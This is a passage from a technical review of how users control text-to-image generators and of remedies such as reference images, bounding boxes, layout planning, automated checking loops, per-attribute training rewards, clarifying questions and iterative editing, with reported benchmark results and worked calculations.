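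A user who makes few attempts may have given up rather than succeeded. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), people with little or no experience averaged 3.5 rounds with plain prompting, and some gave up early. One wanted each picture to show a single doctor, kept getting crowds, and didn't know how to make the request clearer. Three participants in *PromptMap* (2025) stopped because they thought the model couldn't do any better. They may have been right, but the retry experiments show how hard it is for a user to tell a request the model can't fulfil from one it rarely fulfils.

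People seem to make fewer attempts when the output is 3D. Users of *MagicCraft* (2025), which first makes a picture and then an object, averaged 3.3 to 5.2 attempts at the picture, depending on the task, but 1.8 to 2.3 at the object. Some may have needed fewer attempts at the object because the picture was already right. But in *From Prompts to Worlds*, users usually knew what they wanted to change and were put off by long waits, visible costs and controls that were hard to find. Voice users may also have to repeat a request because the system misheard a word.

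Users may also settle for a wrong picture because it looks plausible. Simonen and colleagues showed 48 people prompts alongside pictures made from secretly altered versions of those prompts. In one, a made-up word had replaced "raven", but the scene still looked as if a raven could be there. People were significantly more likely to be satisfied with this picture than with one where the missing "leaves and flowers" were more noticeable. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that people also settle because they tend to fixate on the first solution they see and make small changes to it instead of looking for a better one. They base this on earlier psychological research, not on a test with image generators.

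Regular users don't necessarily feel that they have lost control. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people rated the effect of their usual AI tools on their sense of agency at about 3 out of 5, which meant no change. All eight worked or studied at the researchers' institution and already used AI for creative work, so the sample excluded people who had given up on these tools.

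### When the user can't see the result

Blind and low-vision users face a much wider gulf of evaluation. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), which is about those who make 3D models, their main problem is that they can't check for themselves whether the AI's visual output is right. Many rely on another AI model to describe the picture, and that model can make mistakes too.

Suppose a generator gets 35.8% of pictures right, and a checking model approves 90% of the right pictures and 30% of the wrong ones. The chance that an approved picture is actually right is

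$$\frac{0.358 \times 0.9}{0.358 \times 0.9 + 0.642 \times 0.3} \approx 63\%$$

A blind user who keeps trying until the checker approves a picture would therefore end up with a wrong one more than a third of the time, without knowing it. The approval rates are invented, but small vision-language models are poor at checking exact shades.

In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) call this situation "verification disability", and call having to depend on the model anyway "compelled reliance". They had one model describe a chart and another redraw it from the description alone, then repeated the process. The descriptions and the new charts introduced several kinds of bias, which a blind reader could not have noticed directly.

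People can catch some errors. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), one blind or low-vision participant noticed a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that people often ask a sighted person when the stakes are high. It also shows users several AI descriptions of the same picture, because disagreements can reveal an error unless every model makes the same mistake. Asking a sighted person is more reliable for checking the suitcase's colour, but then the user can't finish the work alone.

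### When surprise is useful

Some creative work benefits from results that the user didn't ask for. One artist interviewed for *PrompTHis* (2024) unexpectedly got robotic animals, liked them and added them to the next prompt. *Defining and Quantifying Creative Behavior in Popular Image Generators* (2025) draws on a theory that treats valuable additions like these as a basis for creative behaviour. On this view, a generator that drew only what the user asked for would be less useful to someone looking for ideas.

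There is also some evidence that control and variety can conflict. When Vafa and colleagues limited a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to fewer seeds, users could steer it more accurately, but it could produce fewer distinct pictures. The conflict isn't inevitable, though, since DALL·E 3 is more capable than DALL·E 2 and was no harder to steer.

Whether an unexpected result helps depends largely on how developed the user's idea is. *Trash to Treasure* (2023) studied people who used generated images to plan a sculpture. Those who started without an idea tried prompts that varied widely in meaning, while those who already had one made smaller changes to refine it. An unexpected shape could help the first group but waste the second group's time. When a user needs a product photograph, a brand colour or a set of matching pictures, an unrequested change is usually an error.

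The evidence for useful surprise consists mostly of interviews, single examples and theory. It shows that people sometimes like accidental results, but not that inaccurate generators lead to better finished work. Control can also help with discovery. Some people in the *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation* study only realised they cared about the lighting when the system offered them a choice. According to the paper, though, its method suits people with a goal better than people who are exploring.

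In *Expandora* (2025), even designers who were exploring ideas wanted some parts of a picture to stay the same while others changed widely, and they found this hard to express in a prompt. A designer might want ten very different hats beside the same teal suitcase. A generator that keeps changing the suitcase, or draws nearly the same hat with every seed, is as unsuitable for this job as it is for a product photograph.

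## Do reference images, layouts, checking and editing give control back?

A user who can't get the suitcase and hat right with a short prompt has several options. Some require more exact instructions from the user, while others leave the extra work to the system or its developer.

| Remedy | What the user supplies | What it helps with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | More words | Details that a short prompt leaves open | The generator still misses some of them |
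| Reference image or sketch | A picture | Shapes and looks that are hard to describe | Unwanted details come along too |
| Boxes | A box for each object | Number, position and size in the picture | A box doesn't settle an object's real size |
| Planning | Nothing | Numbers and positions | The plan can be wrong |
| Checking and retrying | Waiting time | Anything the checker can test | The checker makes mistakes |
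| Extra training | Nothing | Anything the judge can score | The model may learn the judge's mistakes |
| Questions | Answers | Choices that only the user can make | Answering takes time |
| Editing | A picture and an instruction | One error at a time | Other parts of the picture change |

The table leaves out attention corrections such as SynGen because they need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial products don't have.

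### More exact instructions

For its newest image model, GPT-Image-2.6, OpenAI recommends stating the subject, purpose, composition, materials, lighting and colours, and suggests labelled sections for complex requests. The format seems to matter little, since OpenAI advises choosing whichever is easiest to read and update. A detailed prompt specifies what the user wants, but the model must still be able to draw it. In the GenEval 2 tests, longer prompts helped some models much more than others.

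A reference image can show a suitcase that would take a paragraph to describe. *Think, Plan, Paint* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two recent models, BAGEL and Hunyuan Image 3.0, process images. They combine text and images in one sequence, with the text as tokens and the images as compressed grids of numbers, so each region of the new picture can draw on the reference as well as the words.

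A prompt and a reference image can conflict. Suppose the prompt specifies a teal suitcase and the photograph shows a navy one. The user probably wants the shape from the photograph and the colour from the prompt, but attention has no built-in rule about which source takes priority. The result could be teal, navy or something in between. With several references, the colour of one could also end up on an object from another, much as colours leak between words. The newest image model from Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, accepts up to ten references per request.

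OpenAI advises users to number the reference images, give each one a purpose, such as subject, style or background, and explain how to combine them. One sample prompt puts the dog from the second image into the setting of the first. Another dresses a woman in clothes from three photographs and lists what must not change, including her face, pose and body shape. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the model mixes up its references.

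A model can also lose details when nothing conflicts. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana Pro to copy a grid of nine portraits of a character whose eyes blended red, orange, purple and blue. The model then repeatedly copied its latest copy. The exact eye colours were wrong after the second copy, and within five copies only red and blue remained.

Sketches are useful for layout and proportions. A user can draw the hat larger than the suitcase and leave the materials and lighting to the model. In its sample prompt for this, OpenAI tells the model to keep the drawing's layout, proportions and perspective, and to add no new elements.

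### Drawing boxes

Users can place an object more exactly with a box. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* lets them lay out a picture with boxes on a canvas, then edit the finished picture one box at a time. Runware, which offers the model to developers, explains that the boxes go into the prompt as a small table, with a label and coordinates from 0 to 1,000 for each element. *BBQ-to-Image* (Kachlon, Visheratin and colleagues, 2026) also puts RGB colour values in the caption, so a user can change a number and generate the picture again.

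ATLAS, the system that Liu and colleagues built, has special tokens for coordinates. It converts a position $u$, measured from 0 to 1 across or down the picture, into one of 1,000 tokens:

$$q(u) = \min(\lfloor 1000u \rfloor,\ 999)$$

The brackets mean rounding down. If the hat should span 55% to 95% of the width and 30% to 80% of the height, the model receives the word "hat" followed by tokens for 550, 300, 950 and 800.

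To test whether the model follows the boxes, Liu and colleagues started with pictures in which an object was in the right place. They moved its box next to the old position, without any overlap, and generated the picture again. A result passed if

$$\frac{\text{area shared by the object and the new box}}{\text{total area covered by either}} > 0.5$$

The smaller version of ATLAS passed about 90% of the time with one detector and 88% with another, compared with 80% and 77% for PlanGen, an earlier system.

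This is good evidence that boxes control position, but the test is lenient about size. An object with the right centre and shape passes if its width is between about 71% and 141% of the requested width. A box also sets only how large the hat looks in the picture, so the hat could still be a normal-sized one close to the camera.

### Planning the layout first

Drawing boxes takes effort, so some systems have the model do it. ATLAS first writes its reasoning about the objects, their number and their positions. It then writes a list of boxes, which the user can change, and generates the picture from the prompt, the reasoning and the boxes.

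Liu and colleagues trained two versions on 5 million examples. For the examples with plans, a vision-language model marked the objects each prompt required and wrote reasoning leading to that layout. Two of the researchers checked samples and found about 95% of the layouts and 94% of the reasoning accurate. After this training, the researchers rewarded the model for putting objects in their boxes.

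On 500 prompts with complicated spatial requirements, the smaller version scored 72 and its base model, BAGEL, scored 52. The larger version scored 91 and its base model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, scored 69. Nano Banana Pro scored 95 without this method. The same vision-language model annotated the training data and judged the results, so the gains may look somewhat larger than they are.

The next table shows how the smaller version scored, out of 100, on another benchmark when the researchers left out parts of it.

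| Version | Colour | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, without the new training | 91.1 | 78.3 | 70.8 |
| Full ATLAS | 97.1 | 86.0 | 83.4 |
| No written reasoning | 97.3 | 75.2 | 62.3 |
| No boxes | 92.4 | 80.8 | 61.1 |
| Boxes as ordinary text and numbers | 95.1 | 81.2 | 73.0 |

Reasoning and boxes helped most with numbers and positions, which are also what the best generators get wrong most often. But without either one, the trained model counted worse than BAGEL did before training. It may have come to depend on both, so the drop doesn't show how much reasoning or boxes would help an ordinary model.

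The plans also contain errors. On a rule-based check, the smaller version's plans for the complicated prompts scored 49 out of 100, and the larger version's scored 74. Without written reasoning, the scores were 32 and 64.

Commercial products now let developers choose how much planning they want. OpenAI's complexity setting is high by default. For a picture of a football team celebrating, the low and medium settings put a large banner in front of the players, while the high setting put it in the stands. OpenAI notes that more planning may change little when the prompt already specifies the layout, and it recommends starting with the low setting for small edits.

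### Checking the picture and trying again

Users already look at a picture, find the error and try again. EPIC, by Mun and colleagues, automates this:

1. A vision-language model lists the prompt's requirements, such as one suitcase, one hat and a teal suitcase. The list stays fixed, so a later mistake can't change the goal.
2. The system prepares several rewordings that should keep the meaning.
3. An image model draws a picture from one of the rewordings.
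4. Visual tools test each requirement. A detector counts the objects, outlines and depth estimates show their positions, and another model compares each object with words such as "teal suitcase". Each requirement counts as satisfied, uncertain or violated.
5. If everything is satisfied, EPIC returns the picture. Otherwise it chooses a requirement that isn't. It tends to edit the picture if a colour is wrong, and to start a new one if a position is wrong or edits keep failing.
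6. If no picture has passed after 32 runs of the image generator or editor, EPIC returns the best one so far.

A vision-language model can overrule a test that keeps failing, but not one about numbers, lettering or directions such as "left of".

The table compares EPIC with other ways of using the same generator, FLUX.2 klein 9B, on GenEval 2. AM is the Soft-TIFA score for single atoms, and GM is the Soft-TIFA score for whole prompts.

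| Method | GM | AM | Image-model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 34.2 | 79.1 | 1 |
| Best of 32 pictures | 41.6 | 82.4 | 32 |
| RAISE, an earlier checking loop | 52.2 | 86.3 | 19.8 |
| EPIC | 71.5 | 90.3 | 13.6 |

Most of EPIC's checks use different tools from the benchmark's judge, which makes the gain more convincing. But EPIC takes extra time. At 30 to 60 seconds each, 13.6 runs would take roughly 7 to 14 minutes, though small models are usually faster.

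Mun and colleagues also removed one part of EPIC at a time. Without the rewordings, GM fell to 59.7. It fell to 63.7 when a vision-language model replaced the visual tools, and to 64.0 without either editing or new pictures. Choosing at random between editing and starting again gave 65.9. Much of the gain therefore comes from varied attempts and good checks, and less from the rules for choosing the next step.

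The benefit is much less clear for more natural prompts. On 600 of them, EPIC scored 83.3, compared with 81.1 for a single picture, a difference that could be chance. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, people showed no significant preference between EPIC's pictures and those from the other methods, either for matching the prompt or for quality. One reason may be that EPIC's first step, listing the prompt's requirements, can miss some, and the loop can't correct errors in what it doesn't check. An audit by GPT-5.6 Sol found that the list covered every requirement for 98% of GenEval 2 prompts but only 74% of DrawBench prompts.

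Other systems check the picture while it is still forming. A flow-matching model can estimate the finished picture from a noisy one as

$$\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,v_t$$

where $z_t$ is the compressed picture at noise level $t$ and $v_t$ is the predicted direction from the picture to the noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Flow Steering and Parallel Rollout Search for Spatially Grounded Text-to-Image Generation*, have a vision-language model inspect this preview after 40% of the process. The system then tries three continuations: no change, a correction to the faulty area, and a random disturbance. It keeps the one that looks best a few steps later. This raised FLUX.1 dev's average score on a standard benchmark from 0.48 to 0.67, and the time per picture from 12 to 62 seconds. A faster version scored 0.62 in 33 seconds.

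That check may come too late to fix a missing hat. Yu and Lu (2026) found in *CAST* that the main layout settles about 21% of the way through the process in FLUX.2 dev and 14% in Qwen-Image-2512. Chen and colleagues also rewrite the prompt and start again with a new seed if the final score is too low, so part of their gain probably comes from those steps. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion*, instead inspect the picture at regular intervals. When they find an error, they add some noise back while steering away from the error, then remove the noise again with the missing details added to the prompt.

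### When the checker is wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed 1,000 of EPIC's decisions about single requirements. When EPIC marked a requirement as met, it was right 91.7% of the time. But it identified only 61.8% of the requirements that the pictures met, and only 36.7% of those about actions and roles, such as who is chasing whom.

Wrongly accepting a requirement lets a bad picture through. If a seven-atom picture passes every check and each verdict is independently right 91.7% of the time, the whole picture is right only $0.917^7 \approx 55\%$ of the time. The true figure may be higher, because errors tend to fall on the same pictures. Wrongly rejecting a requirement wastes time and may lead EPIC to edit or discard a good picture.

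More attempts don't solve the first problem. If the blind user in the earlier example had a hundred attempts instead of ten, the share of approved pictures that are right would stay the same, because the same checker judges every picture.

Checking each detail seems to work better than judging the whole picture. In *FiRe*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained one model to draw a picture, split the prompt into small requirements, check the picture against each one and correct what is wrong. On GenEval++, a harder variant of GenEval, the model's score rose from 0.379 to 0.491 after two rounds of correction. The score of Janus-R1, which judges the picture as a whole, fell from 0.290 to 0.285. The two models were trained differently, so the checking method may not account for all of the difference.

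A model that checks its own work may also overlook its mistakes. Tang and colleagues asked Nano Banana Pro to add one apple at a time to a picture of a table. In one run, the model's summary of its reasoning confirmed a new total of eight apples for three edits in a row, while the picture still showed seven. On the next edit, the model added a whole row of apples.

### Rewarding the model for each correct atom

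Developers can also use a checker during training, so users don't have to wait for repeated checks. They usually generate a group of pictures for each prompt, score them with the checker, and adjust the model to make the better ones more likely.

Training a model to make pictures people like may do little to help it follow the prompt. Yu and Lu examined PickScore, which predicts what people prefer, on 307,772 pictures from four strong models. Given two pictures for the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2's measure of prompt-following ranked the same one higher only 53% to 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

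CAST, the method that Yu and Lu developed, scores every atom separately. For each prompt, the model makes 16 pictures, and a vision-language judge gives each atom $k$ a score $s_k$ based on the probability of the correct answer. If $\mu_k$ is the average of that atom's scores over the 16 pictures and $\sigma_k$ is their standard deviation, the atom's relative score is

$$A_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

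The table shows this for one picture, with made-up scores.

| Atom | This picture | Group average | Standard deviation | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suitcase is teal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.5 |
| The hat is orange | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −2.0 |

A single average would give this picture 0.55, slightly below the group's 0.6, and so make the good suitcase a little less likely too. CAST avoids this by estimating where the evidence for each atom lies. The reward for a small patch $p$ of the picture is

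$$M_p = \sum_k A_k\, w_{k,p}$$

where $w_{k,p}$ is the judge's attention to that patch for atom $k$. Patches on the suitcase get mostly positive rewards and patches on the hat mostly negative ones. CAST also adds its random variation during the early steps, while the layout is still forming.

The next table shows GenEval 2 scores after training. The overall score appears to be AM.

| Reward used in training | FLUX.2 dev, overall | FLUX.2 dev, numbers | Qwen-Image-2512, overall | Qwen-Image-2512, numbers |
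|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 83.2 | 66.2 | 78.0 | 67.1 |
| How attractive the picture is | 81.9 | 64.2 | 77.9 | 67.2 |
| One average over all atoms | 84.5 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 70.5 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 70.9 | 80.8 | 72.4 |

A gain of 2.8 points per atom adds up over a long prompt. If atoms were independent, FLUX.2 dev's chance of getting all seven right would rise from about 28% to 35%. The training used 2,048 pictures and a total of about 33 processor-hours, spread over several high-end graphics processors.

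Yu and Lu put more weight on 50 hard prompts, where CAST's gain was 1.9 times that of the single average for FLUX.2 dev and 3.1 times for Qwen-Image-2512. These ratios compare two improvements, so they don't mean that the model got three times as many prompts right. They chose the 50 prompts from those on which FLUX.2 dev's scores varied most between attempts. Such prompts suit this kind of training because the model already gets them right sometimes and can learn from those successes.

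The main weakness is that the same judge provides both the rewards and the benchmark scores. A model could raise its score by learning to make pictures that this judge wrongly marks as correct. Scores on a separate test of overall quality rose slightly, so there is no sign that the pictures got worse, but that test doesn't rule out the problem. Grades from people, or from a very different judge, would give better evidence. Soft-TIFA's judge in the GenEval 2 study was much harsher than people on relations such as "chasing", and training with rewards from a judge like that would discourage many correct pictures.

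### Asking the user first

No checker can tell whether the user wants a leather suitcase if the prompt doesn't mention leather, but a system can guess or ask. Questions with picture options reduced the number of images people generated in the *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation* study, but questions alone didn't reduce the number of rounds in the virtual reality experiment with previews.

A simple calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. If $p$ is the chance that the system's guess is wrong, $R$ is the time it takes the user to correct a wrong guess, and $q$ is the time it takes to answer a question, asking saves time when

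$$pR > q$$

If $R$ is 150 seconds, about the time users spent on each image in *Brief2Design*, and $q$ is 15 seconds, a question saves time when the guess would be wrong more than 10% of the time. If half of all users would reject the default material, asking saves an average of $75 - 15 = 60$ seconds. If only one in twenty would, asking takes more time than it saves. The best systems would therefore ask only a few questions, about the choices that users change most often.

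Clarifying questions don't help when the request is already clear but the generator can't follow it. In the EPIC tests, T2I-Copilot, a system that resolves ambiguities before drawing, raised GM on GenEval 2 only from 34.2 to 36.6, probably because those prompts leave little to interpret. It had the highest score, 85.8, on the 600 more natural prompts. This fits the idea that interpretation matters more for everyday requests, but the test was automatic, so it doesn't show how real users would respond to questions.

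### Editing a finished picture

When only the suitcase's colour is wrong, editing the image looks better than generating a new one. OpenAI recommends naming the one thing to change and listing what must stay the same. Users of GPT-Image-2.6 can also circle the object they want to change. In OpenAI's example, both versions of the model turned a circled vase cobalt blue, kept the dried stems in it and removed the circle. OpenAI still advises comparing the rest of the picture with the original.

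This advice is sensible because the model usually redraws the whole picture for each edit. If each edit has a 99% chance of leaving each of the prompt's six other atoms intact, the chance that all six are still intact after ten edits is only $0.99^{60} \approx 55\%$.

*Banana100* measured how pictures change over many edits. Tang and colleagues started with 13 generated pictures and had Nano Banana Pro edit each one 100 times, using each result as the next input. They repeated this with different instructions and settings, which gave 28,000 pictures and cost about $4,000. Most of the instructions asked only for an exact copy, so any change in those cases was an error.

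Damage was obvious after about 5 to 10 edits. Noise built up, textures disappeared and some pictures turned greenish. The model also got worse at following simple instructions. When Tang and colleagues asked it to add a different fruit each time, it sometimes replaced a fruit that was already there. Asking it to remove the noise didn't help. Keeping all the edits in one conversation, where the earlier clean pictures were still available, didn't help either.

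Three other models, Nano Banana 2, FLUX.2 dev and Qwen-Image-Edit, also damaged the pictures over 20 edits, each in a different way. Most users make far fewer than 100 edits, but someone refining a design could plausibly make five to ten.

Automatic quality scores often miss this damage. Tang and colleagues tested 23 scores, and 21 rated some of the damaged pictures above cleaner ones. BRISQUE, a score for which lower is better, went from 34.1 for a clean picture to −9.8 after 20 copies. The first mention of the noise in Nano Banana Pro's reasoning came after an average of 20 to 37 edits, depending on the picture. A checking loop that relies on such scores could keep editing a picture long after a person would have stopped.

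OpenAI recommends requesting one change at a time and using each result as the next input. This makes it easier to see what each edit did, but it also passes the picture through the model more times. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* warns that repeated edits can change details the user wanted to keep. Someone with five small corrections may get a better result by requesting them together on the original picture, if the model can handle all five.

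The safest method is to copy only the changed area back into the original. If $m$ is 1 inside that area and 0 outside it, each pixel of the final picture is

$$x_{\text{final}} = m\,x_{\text{edited}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{original}}$$

Everything outside the area then stays exactly the same, however many edits the user makes. This works well for changing a colour, but it is harder when the suitcase becomes larger, because the copied area must also include the changes to its shadow and its reflection on the floor.
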